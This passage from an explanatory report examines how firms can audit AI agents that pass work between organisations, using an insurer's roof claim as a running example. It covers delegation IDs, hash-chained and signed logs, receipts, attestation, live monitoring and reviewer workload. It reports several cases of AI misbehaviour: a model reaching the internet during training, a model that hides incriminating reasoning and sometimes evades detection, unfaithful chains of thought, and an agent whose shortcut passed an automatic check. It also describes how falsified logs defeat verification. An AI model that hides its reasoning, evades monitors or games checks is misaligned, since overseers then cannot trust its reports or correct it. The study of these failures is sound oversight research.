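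Passing on the ID also helps only one side. The software supplier Aion's extension to the protocol sends trace IDs to the called agent and tells it not to return trace information with its answer. Both sides are supposed to look up the records in a shared log store. Two departments may have such a store, but an insurer and its assessor usually won't, so the insurer's trace would end with its own request.

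The request should at least be on record. The monitoring company Honeycomb advises that the calling agent, not the called one, should create the span for a call between agents. The insurer would then have a record of the handover even if the assessor kept none.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define what such a span contains, including the agent's ID, name and version, the conversation's ID, the model, the number of word fragments processed and any error. The full text of messages is optional. A version from late April 2026 separates calls to remote agents from calls to agents within the same program, and adds a span for a whole workflow.

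These fields help a developer find out which version of an agent failed. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* argues that an auditor needs to know who authorised the agent and under what constraints, and that the conventions do not address this. The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, writes that the project moved them to a separate repository in June and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

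In April 2026 Krishnachaitanyakc proposed a field that would show where agents hand over work, in *Add gen_ai.agent.invocation.trigger attribute to invoke_agent spans*. Its value would be "agent" when another agent had delegated the work and "direct" otherwise. According to the proposal, a span for agent B inside agent A's span shows only that B ran while A was running, and A may not have delegated anything to B. The field would help the insurer count handovers, but it would not identify the delegation, and both a user's request and a scheduled job would appear as "direct".

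*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) proposes audit fields for Agent2Agent calls. They record the workflow, the calling and called agents, the task number, the requested skill, the permissions and the outcome. They are more useful than the OpenTelemetry fields for finding out who asked whom to do what. However, calls are linked through spans and their parent spans, so the chain of delegation would still break wherever a delegation continued in a new trace. The task number is nearly a delegation ID for a single handover, so adding a field for the parent task would fix much of this problem.

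| Proposal | How it links actions | What it records about the delegation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | Parent spans and a conversation number | No dedicated field |
| Kubernetes | Parent spans, with one trace ID for repeated attempts | The user who delegated authority |
| Roitman | Parent spans, a workflow ID and a task number | The calling and called agents and the permissions |
| *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* | Parent spans and other causal links | The IDs of the delegation and its parent |
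| *SARC* | The whole chain in every entry | Every principal and agent, and the authority they had in common |
| The Splunk researchers' gateway | Trace IDs where available | The delegation ID, the originating user and, optionally, the parent |

Firms that use the existing trace headers could send a delegation ID without waiting for a new standard. Kubernetes proposes carrying its user and agent identifiers in a second header called Baggage, and the insurer could put D2 there too. The assessor's gateway would still have to check that the insurer had issued D2, because the header is ordinary text that any program along the way can change.

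## Making one organisation's records usable as evidence by another

Suppose the insurer asks whether the assessor's agent looked at all twelve photographs of the roof, and the assessor sends a log indicating that it did. The insurer wants to check the assessor's conduct, but the assessor's own software wrote the log, so the insurer can't tell whether it is accurate or somebody altered it after the complaint.

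*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks for building agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. In all sixteen, only the harness that runs the agent writes the agent's record. A language model audited the source code, and a model from another company also found no independently checkable record. People did not check this particular finding, so it depends on the two models having read the code correctly.

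A record can also mislead without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Dai and colleagues noticed only because separate software had kept a copy of the messages.

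### Five conditions for a usable record

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, argue that a record must meet five conditions before an outsider can reach a defensible verdict on an agent's conduct:

- It contains every relevant action in enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry for a database query is of little use without the query.
- It covers the whole course of the work, including failed attempts, retries and approvals. A transfer of photographs may look routine until the reader learns that a rule had blocked the agent's first attempt.
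- It holds the information needed to check the rules that applied.
- It traces responsibility from the agent that acted back to the first principal, for which the delegation IDs of the previous section are useful.
- It is intact, and a reader can verify this.

The third condition leads to the paper's main formal result. If a field that a rule needs is missing from every relevant entry, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many entries there are. Suppose the insurer allows the assessor's agent to send photographs of a home's interior to another firm only if the homeowner has consented. Checking this requires knowing what the photograph showed, where it went, and whether the homeowner had consented. If the log has no field for consent, nobody can use it to check whether the agent followed this rule, even if it records every transfer.

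Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not deep, because it follows almost directly from what "needs" means. It is also slightly too strict for everyday rules. For example, a photograph of the outside of the roof complies with or without consent, so the insurer could clear that transfer without the missing field. The result is still a good reason to settle the rules before choosing what to log, because a log designed for finding software faults is unlikely to record consent.

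Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, extends this from claims about single actions to claims about many, such as "a person approves every external email". The records can support a claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable. Proof that one external email was sent without approval is enough to contradict this example. Supporting it takes evidence that the records include every external email and that a person approved each one.

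In Zhao's invented example, the agent's log for one email contains a click on "confirm" in the chat window. The firm's authorisation server has a complete log for the period, but it contains no approval for that email. The firm's policy requires an approval from the server, so this email contradicts the claim. The firm lost the server's log for another email while moving its storage. That email may have been approved and the record lost, so Zhao calls the case undecidable and would report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. This is fair, because treating every gap as a violation would condemn firms that were only careless with their records, and treating gaps as compliance would reward firms for losing logs.

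### Tests of the framework

Nian and colleagues support their framework with three studies, each of a tool they built. In the first, a program scanned the code of six open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, 269 of which it rated critical. About 64% concerned tools that don't check what the model sends them.

The scan found security flaws, not missing records. Projects that neglect basic security may well keep poor records too, but the scan did not test this. The number is also uncertain, because a later version of the program classed 615 of its 680 findings in OpenClaw as probable false alarms. The sixteen frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined are more direct evidence about records.

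The second study tested Aegis, a gateway that checks each tool call against a set of rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a tamper-evident record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay is a poor reason not to keep such records. Aegis also blocked all 48 prepared attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. However, its records identified the agent that made the call but not the full chain of principals behind it, which the insurer would need.

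The third study tested what an investigator could recover without logs. The researchers slightly altered each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, which left a statistical pattern in the text. In systems of four to six agents, they matched 82% to 87% of the word fragments to the agent that had written them. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, the method attributed 22% to 24% correctly, compared with at most 4% for the alternative methods.

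The method could help if the assessor's estimate had passed through several agents and their logs had disappeared, but every operator would have to embed the pattern in advance. It identifies who wrote a passage, but not which photographs an agent opened or whether the agent followed a rule. None of the three studies took one deployed system through a complete audit, and none examined a commercial system.

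### A hash chain with three entries

A hash function turns any data into a short number called a hash, and even a small change produces a different hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the previous entry's hash. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for sealing records of agents' work, hash chains go back to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

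A toy hash function shows how this works. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds 13 times the number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0. Suppose the assessor's agent opened only nine of the twelve photographs, and the assessor later changes "9" to "12" and recalculates the hashes.

| Entry | Original content | Original hash | Content after the change | Recalculated hash |
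|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Received 12 photographs | 156 | Received 12 photographs | 156 |
| 2 | Opened 9 photographs | 209 | Opened 12 photographs | 248 |
| 3 | Sent an estimate of $480 | 703 | Sent an estimate of $480 | 976 |

If the assessor changes only the text of entry 2, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 248 instead of the stored 209. If it also replaces 209 with 248, entry 3's hash no longer matches, because it depends on entry 2's. If it recalculates entry 3 as well, the chain is consistent again, and only someone who had kept the number 703 would notice the change.

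The assessor therefore has to give its latest hash to an outsider regularly, for example by sending it to the insurer every evening. Specialists call this anchoring. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents from a separate computer, depends on such an anchor to expose a complete rewrite of the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log kept entirely within the operator's systems still requires trust in the operator. Anchoring protects an entry only once the hash has been sent. If the assessor changed the entry at noon and sent the hash that evening, the insurer would receive 976 and have no reason to doubt it.

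A digital signature also shows who vouches for the record. The assessor signs the number 703 with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The insurer can then prove to an auditor that the number came from the assessor. If the assessor later produces a signed log of the same work that ends in 976, the insurer has two conflicting versions, both signed by the assessor.

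Signatures need upkeep to remain useful. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) points out that a later reviewer must know whose key signed a record and whether that key was valid at the time of signing. The date inside a signed record is also only the signer's claim.

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The ranking leaves out who holds the anchor, such as a copy of earlier hashes, against which a log can be checked. If no outside party holds one, an assessor could rewrite and re-sign its whole signed log. An insurer that had collected the hashes of an unsigned chain would at least notice if the chain were rewritten.

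### What a valid chain leaves open

A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. Dai and colleagues added a chain to aider, another coding harness, and made it keep false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28. Similarly, if the assessor's software had recorded "opened 12 photographs" from the start, the chain would have ended in 976 without anyone altering an entry.

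Zhao uses the same kind of proof as the Splunk researchers to show that no check of the log alone can rule out omissions. In one possible history, an agent sent two emails, both with approval. In another, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log and its signatures are identical in both histories, so nobody can tell from them whether the agent always had approval, even with more signatures on the same entries.

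Careful reading doesn't reliably expose altered records either. Dai and colleagues changed one thing in each of 115 records and asked language models and people whether each copy, altered or intact, was genuine. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the intact ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies but also 42% of the intact ones. People voting in groups of three flagged 37% and 10%, respectively.

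A second record that the harness did not write worked much better. Separate software logged every message between the harness and the model, along with the programs the harness started and the files it changed. Fixed rules then compared the two records. Entries missing from the harness's record counted as omissions, and entries found only in the harness's record counted as additions or changes. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 intact records.

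An earlier test was less accurate: it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 intact records until the researchers added exceptions. The rules apparently need to be adapted to each record format. All the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the success rates may not hold for long jobs.

In the insurer's chain, the assessor would also run the separate software, so it could alter both records. Dai and colleagues suggest also checking the records against copies kept by the company that provides the model. In their study, the provider's copies of 708 model calls matched the second record exactly. If the assessor rents its model, the provider's copies could show whether all twelve photographs reached the model. The insurer would need the provider to keep those copies and agree to release them.

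### Records signed by both sides of a handover

Two firms take part in a handover, so each can keep a record of it that the other does not control. For example, the assessor could sign each request it sends, and the subcontractor could sign a receipt for each request it receives.

| In the assessor's log | In the subcontractor's records | What the insurer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A transfer | A matching receipt | Both firms confirm the transfer |
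| No transfer | A receipt and the assessor's signed request | The assessor's log is incomplete |
| A transfer | No receipt | The request did not arrive, or the subcontractor did not issue or keep a receipt |
| No transfer | No receipt | There was no transfer, or neither firm recorded it |

The second row needs the assessor's signature because the subcontractor could otherwise have invented the request. Alshammari and Bahsi likewise require the receiver's own signature as proof of receipt, rather than a successful transmission or an entry in the sender's log. A valid receipt shows that the subcontractor acknowledged the photographs, but it doesn't show whether its agent analysed them properly.

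*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a system that lets an agent's owner collect such receipts without going through the operator. The service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The signed authorisation that the agent presents contains the owner's encryption key. If the assessor's agent had to present an authorisation containing the insurer's key, the insurer could read the subcontractor's receipts directly. Each receipt takes up 467 bytes. In tests on a laptop with a simulated log, a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds to create and 0.28 milliseconds to check, excluding network time.

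The obstacle is adoption, because services gain nothing by issuing receipts. Figuera put adoption at zero in 2026. Receipts can also be incomplete or false. A public log could return ten valid receipts when twenty exist, and the insurer would have to download the whole log or search several independent ones to discover that some were missing. Two firms could agree to issue false receipts or none. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) states that no receipt system can detect a transaction that never reached the witness. If an agent leaves three photographs unopened, no other firm is involved at that moment, so none could issue a receipt that exposed the omission.

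### Joining the records of several firms

Reid and colleagues call the gap between different firms' logs a "broken attribution chain". They propose fixing it with a "federated audit infrastructure" in which agents have identities that every participant can verify, each participant signs the records of its own agents' actions, and a shared log exposes later changes to those records.

Each of the three firms in the insurer's chain would sign its own segment. An investigator could follow the delegation IDs from one segment to the next and check that the hash of what one firm sent matches the hash of what the next received. Reid and colleagues note that a signature records a participant's commitment to the accuracy of its account, but does not prove that an action happened. That commitment has some value, because an assessor that had signed "opened 12 photographs" could not later dismiss the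 entry as an informal note.

Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that identify websites, shows that tamper-evident logs can work across the whole internet. But claim files, unlike website certificates, are not public documents. The firms would also have to agree on a format. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes an IETF draft that combines a common format for agent audits with hash chains and optional signatures.

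Alshammari and Bahsi have built a prototype for records that cross organisational boundaries. It bundles the evidence for each message, which can include the sender's signature, proof that a log contains the message, an outside witness's signature on the log, the delegated authority and the receiver's receipt. A reviewer can check the bundle offline, even if the assessor has closed down. In a test using 300 invented healthcare cases with four events each, the prototype rejected all 17 examples with missing or faulty evidence. However, one administration controlled the keys of both the log and the witness, so the test did not show how the system would work with an independent witness. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how several firms, each with part of the record, could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing all of it.

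### Hardware that vouches for the software

The insurer could trust the assessor's log more if it knew which program wrote the log. Some processors can show this through remote attestation. As the software loads, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The insurer compares the hash with that of a logging program it has already inspected. Many of these processors also protect the program's memory from whoever runs the computer, so the assessor could not easily alter the program or its entries while the program is running.

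*InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a protocol for agents of different organisations. The protocol keeps each agent's signing key in a "kernel", a protected program that the agent can't read, so an agent tricked by a malicious document couldn't extract the key. The paper concludes that a valid signature shows that the agent performed the recorded action, unless somebody compromised the kernel. It proposes assessing that possibility from how well the hardware protects the key and from attestation records. The conclusion also requires the kernel to have observed the action itself. If the kernel signs whatever the agent reports, the signature proves only that the agent reported it.

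Attestation cannot show that an inspected program is free of errors or that the agent had no other way to reach its tools. The recorder's location also matters. Dai and colleagues made a harness tell the model that a failed software test had passed. The log of messages to the model contained the false result, but the log of the programs that had run revealed the falsehood in all 11 cases. An attested recorder of the messages to the model would have certified the false result.

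Cloud companies already rent out computers with attestation, so the hardware is fairly mature. Its use for agents' records is still immature, judging by the sixteen frameworks whose records no outsider could check. The time it would add to a long job is also uncertain, and can't be estimated from the 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis or the timings for Sello, which cover ordinary software and signatures.

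### Disclosing part of a record

The assessor may be willing to show the insurer one entry but not its whole log, which also covers other clients. A plain hash chain makes this awkward. *CATP* (2026), a design for signed receipts of authorisation decisions, supplies the day's chain up to the selected entry but no later entries.

A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, needs much less data. In a log of four entries with hashes A, B, C and D, the assessor hashes A and B together to get AB, C and D to get CD, and AB and CD to get a final hash, the root, which it signs. To prove that the second entry is in the log, the assessor reveals that entry along with A and CD. The insurer calculates B, then AB, then the root, and compares the result with the signed root. The other three entries stay hidden. Proving that an entry is in a log of a million takes only 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes with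 SHA-256.

A hash alone may not hide a simple entry. If the insurer knows that an entry contains a repair price below $10,000 in whole dollars, it can hash every possible price and look for a match. The assessor can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

Sometimes the insurer needs only a fact about an entry, not the entry itself. Reid and colleagues suggest "verifiable claims with selective disclosure", which would let an agent prove that it has sufficient funds without revealing its balance. Zero-knowledge proofs can do this. For example, the assessor could use one to prove that its recorded payments to subcontractors totalled no more than $500 without showing any single payment. The proof would still be valid if the assessor had left a payment out of the log, because it covers only logged payments.

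These methods differ widely in maturity and in how much computation they need. Merkle proofs are established and need little. Sello checks a receipt, including its Merkle proof, in 0.28 milliseconds, and the ProofTrail project already applies Merkle proofs to agents' tool calls. Zero-knowledge proofs of simple facts, such as a total being below a limit, are practical in other fields. Proving that a large language model analysed a photograph correctly takes far more computation, and a firm should not plan on it for routine claims.

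### Confidentiality and trade secrets

The assessor has legitimate reasons to withhold some records. Its agent's instructions may contain what it has learned from years of pricing repairs, and its logs may name other insurers or reveal what it pays subcontractors. The photographs show the inside of somebody's home, and every extra copy could leak. But withholding even one field may make a rule impossible to check. If the assessor removed every recipient's name, for example, the records would not show whether photographs had gone only to approved firms.

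Reid and colleagues do not expect organisations to open their agents fully to one another. Several of the proposals let a firm keep its content private while giving others something to check. "A Black Box for Agentic Processes" keeps sensitive records with the organisation and places only their hashes outside. Sello's receipts also contain hashes of what the agent sent and received. The insurer can hash its own copy of a photograph and compare the result with the hash in the receipt, but it cannot use the hashes to read files it never had. Anyone can still see which service signed a receipt and which receipts belong to the same authorisation, so a competitor could learn how often the assessor used a particular subcontractor.

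Keeping personal data for years conflicts with a homeowner's wish to have it deleted. The aiAuthZ design encrypts sensitive content and calculates each row's hash from a digest of the content and the decision made about it, so the operator can later erase the content and the hash chain can still be verified. An auditor could then confirm that the agent had permission to open a particular file, but could no longer see what was in it. Before choosing an erasure date, the firms should therefore settle how long disputes can arise.

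Zhao's approach is the most useful for an ordinary contract between an insurer and an assessor. The two firms first write down the exact claim to be checked, the period and actions it covers, who writes each record, and what would count as a violation. A second writer, such as a mail gateway that the agent cannot control, then keeps only the fields needed to check that claim. To check that interior photographs went only to approved firms with consent, the insurer would need each photograph's type, hash and recipient, the consent and the time, but not the agent's instructions or the price the agent paid.

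A short list can leave out evidence that is needed later, because nobody can foresee every dispute. If the homeowner complained that the agent had ignored a hole in the roof, a record of transfers would not help, and the evidence might be in the instructions that the assessor had kept secret. The assessor could keep the fuller record encrypted, give the insurer only its hash, and open the record to an independent examiner if a dispute arose. The examiner could then use the hash to check that the assessor had not changed the record since handing the hash over. Whether the insurer could force the assessor to open the record depends on contracts and law, which a later section covers.

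## Watching and stopping work while it runs

Signed records could eventually show the insurer that the assessor's agent opened only nine of the twelve photographs, but the insurer may have paid the claim by then. A monitor watching the work as it happens could alert the insurer sooner. The monitor may be a person, a program with fixed rules or another language model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's "monitorability" as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. How well the insurer can tell this depends largely on where the monitor is placed.

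### Four places for a monitor

| Location | What a monitor there can see | What it misses | What it can stop, and whom it can alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal (the insurer) | Its own agent's work, messages to and from the assessor, the estimate, later complaints | The other agents' tool calls and reasoning | Its own agent and the payment; its own staff |
| Operator (the assessor) | Its agent's instructions, tool calls and results, and any reasoning the model provider releases | The insurer's policy records, work inside the subcontractor | Its own agent; its own staff and, if it chooses, the insurer |
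| Provider of the assessor's model | Everything the model reads and writes, and activity inside the model | Effects that no tool reports back, agents that use other providers' models | The model's replies; its customer, the assessor |
| Platform between the firms | Messages and calls from many firms that pass through it | Work inside each firm, traffic by other routes | Messages in transit and a member's access; its members |

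The insurer can observe less of the work than anyone else involved, but it knows the most about what the work is for. Only the insurer can compare the estimate with both the original photographs and the policy. The model provider could see that nine photographs reached the model without knowing that the claim had twelve. The insurer can also always withhold payment.

Alerts also tend to go to the provider's customer. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, explains that OpenAI can stop a request and alert the project that made it. If the assessor's agent used one of these models, the assessor would get the alert. The guide advises showing the error to the user or operator responsible for the task, who should compare the agent's actions with the intended work. The insurer knows best what work it intended, but it would hear of the alert only if the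 assessor passed it on.

This monitor runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor detects a problem. A monitor that approved each action first could prevent more harm, but the agent would have to wait for it. According to AINews, OpenAI's long-term plans for monitoring its own coding agents include checks before an action happens.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors its internal research in several layers. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every word fragment and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. An assessor that rents its model could not run the detectors itself, because it has no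 access to the model's internal activity.

In September 2026, a model reached the internet while OpenAI was training it. OpenAI's system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Although the person responded quickly, agents working at the average pace of the July attack on Hugging Face, one action every 22 seconds, would have taken about 49 actions in those 18 minutes.

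Not all work gets this attention. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's alerts reached people only during working hours, and that Anthropic checked some internal traffic by sampling 0.2% of it. If the sampling is random, a problem confined to one transcript has a 1 in 500 chance of being in the sample, and a problem in 100 transcripts has an 18% chance of appearing there at least once. The insurer therefore learns little from an assessor's assurance that it monitors its agents, unless the assurance also covers the share of work checked and the hours when somebody responds.

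### What an agent's written reasoning is worth

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. The insurer usually can't read the chain of thought of the assessor's agent. The model's developer may withhold the full text because competitors could train models on it. The assessor may withhold whatever it receives because the text can reveal its pricing methods or other clients' data. The Agent2Agent protocol doesn't require either of them to share it.

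Even official testers have faced restrictions. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), OpenAI temporarily asked the AI Security Institute (AISI) to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning of OpenAI's models. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

There are good reasons to want access to an agent's reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that training usually rewards a model for its final answer without directly grading its reasoning. The reasoning may therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone, but warned that this advantage might be fragile.

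The reasoning can also be incomplete. In an April 2025 Anthropic experiment described by Exame, researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to a problem.

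In an AISI simulation, one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed records in which another, GPT-6 Astra, had broken the rules. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it received only the log of actions, and 51% when it also received the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI published neither the number of records nor an explanation. The reviewer may have accepted plausible justifications for actions it would otherwise have questioned. AISI warns that models from one family may share blind spots, but that cannot fully explain the difference, because the same two models took part in both conditions.

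Late-2026 reports from developers and testers suggest that a model's reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for monitoring it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to check models that don't rely only on their reasoning.

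The same overview reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on written reasoning, some of the difference could come from Astra being harder to monitor.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) examined possible causes at OpenAI by measuring how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how far they can control what they write. Better initial training and some design changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second. The researchers acknowledge that these measures are imperfect substitutes for measuring monitorability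 itself, but both suggest that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that, in AISI's tests of models before release, many of the properties that monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Results from tests may also not carry over to ordinary work. Exame cites an OpenAI study that counted how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. Depending on the model, this happened in 57% to 84% of attempts at one test but in 5% to 24% of the real coding sessions examined.

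Reading an agent's written reasoning can therefore reveal problems, but finding none is weak evidence that there are none. The insurer would learn more from a live record of which photographs the agent opened than from the agent's account of how carefully it had looked at them.

### How many alarms a person can review

Most automated monitors eventually pass some cases to a person. Suppose that an operator runs N agents, each takes a actions per hour, the monitor flags a share f of the actions, and a person needs m minutes to review each one. The number of people who must review without a break is

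N × a × f × m / 60

An assessor with 40 agents that each take 90 actions an hour has 3,600 actions an hour to monitor. If the monitor flags 2% of them, it raises 72 alarms an hour. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, the alarms would occupy six people full time. All of these figures are assumptions, and the result is especially sensitive to the share of actions flagged and the time each review takes.

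| Share flagged | Alarms an hour | Reviewers needed at 5 minutes each | Reviewers needed at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.6 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.5% | 18 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 2% | 72 | 6 | 36 |
| 10% | 360 | 30 | 180 |

When several agents share a task, the messages they exchange can take half an hour to read. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, cite a study in which five agents answered a geography question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about 30 minutes to read at 240 words a minute.

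If the assessor has only two reviewers and each alarm takes five minutes, the backlog grows by 48 alarms an hour. After eight hours, 384 alarms are waiting, which would take both reviewers another 16 hours to clear. They could keep up by spending only 100 seconds on each alarm, but a manager who looked only at the queue would not notice that the reviews had become shorter.

Most of the alarms may also be false. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 80% of those, about three of the 72 hourly alarms are genuine. A reviewer would dismiss 24 false alarms for every real one. Reid and colleagues warn that repeated requests wear down people's attention until they approve by reflex, and that this can happen long before any failure is visible.

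Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If alarms exceed it, the operator should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. With two reviewers and the figures above, the assessor could run 13 agents, not 40. They also suggest letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, and inserting known errors among the cases to measure how many the reviewers catch under a normal workload.

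OpenAI's early figures show that automated filtering can make the human review load much smaller. AINews reports that OpenAI's internal monitor examined tens of millions of coding sessions over about five months and sent roughly 1,000 to people, or about seven a day. Many of those came from deliberate tests. The figures do not show how many problems the monitor missed.

### Responsibility without the means to supervise

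Passi and Singh argue that putting a person "in the loop" often makes that person responsible for harm they can't prevent. They say people can step in effectively only if they know what the agent can and can't do, can observe its work, and have real control over it. Builders tend to supply approval prompts and pause buttons because these are easier to design than a usable account of what the agent has done. When something fails, the user takes the blame for a system that others designed, a role the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone".

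Their evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated averages for each fly and then combined them. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The lead researcher found the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's steps, and called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

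Live monitoring was more practical when it focused on a few revealing signs. For a task about walking, the same researcher used a simple graph of the left and right legs, which should move alternately. If they didn't, something had already gone wrong. But the graph could look right even when every label was off by one video frame because two programming languages count differently. Passi and Singh conclude that builders should show people the cues that matter for a task instead of a scrolling log of everything.

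The laboratory mostly examined runs after they had finished. Its few cases, all from one team, can't establish how often supervision fails, but they do show how a correct answer can mislead a competent person with full access. The insurer's claims handler has less information than that. The handler approves the payment and may be held responsible for it, but the assessor decides which records exist and the insurer's managers decide how much time the handler has to read them.

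Surveys of software developers, who have the most experience of supervising agents, support part of this argument. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers' oversight starts when they configure an agent and plan its task, and continues through improvised checks that change over time. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produced, and only 20% logged or audited agents' actions.

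Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven kinds of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that hold passwords, and 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, so careful code review did not reliably come with close review of the agent's actions. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny.

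Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review. Half of the respondents both said that agents reduced their workload and rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding.

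These findings are self-reported, the sample does not represent all developers, and the associations do not establish causes. But the respondents chose their agents, could see the files and understood the work. If they often approve actions without reading them, an insurer should not expect much scrutiny from a claims handler who sees only a request from another firm's agent.

### Patterns that no single organisation can see

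Some problems are invisible to every participant even if each monitors its own agents perfectly. Suppose somebody sends photographs of one damaged roof to five insurers. Each insurer sees one plausible claim, and only a monitor that compares claims across all five can detect that the photographs show the same roof. Reid and colleagues call this a "population-scale monitoring gap".

Sellers' pricing agents in an online marketplace could keep prices well above the competitive level without being told to collude and without any messages between the sellers. This could happen if each agent learns that competitors match its price cuts and often follow its price rises. The marketplace could detect the pattern by comparing price changes and suspend the agents involved.

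Agents can also cause trouble when many of them react to the same signal. If thousands of customers' agents switch to whichever insurer has just cut its price, the surge may make that insurer raise its price again and send them all to the next one. Reid and colleagues suggest automatic pauses like those on stock exchanges. They point to the Flash Crash of 2010, when algorithmic trading, though not language models, helped to briefly erase about $1 trillion from US share values.

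Shared monitoring reduces privacy, because finding the few suspicious claims requires information about all the others. The operator of a central monitor for roof claims would hold data on homeowners who had done nothing wrong and could learn which insurers use which assessors. The monitor might also expose prices to competitors. With a million claims a year, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would put 1,000 honest homeowners under suspicion at every insurer that received the alerts.

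Participants can reduce this drawback by sharing less. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks shared patterns instead of customer data to improve fraud detection. Reid and colleagues cite the trial as a sign that firms want such cooperation, but give no figures for how much fraud it found. The insurers could share fingerprints of photographs rather than the photographs, although an exact fingerprint would miss a cropped copy. They would also need to agree on who investigates a match, how long to keep the data and how a homeowner can challenge an alert.

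### Stopping work at a distance

When a monitor finds a problem, the insurer's request to cancel the work has to pass through the assessor to reach the subcontractor. If each firm's system checks for new instructions every five minutes, the subcontractor's agent may keep working for ten minutes after the insurer's request. If the assessor's system marks its own task "canceled" but doesn't pass the request on, the subcontractor's agent may finish the job.

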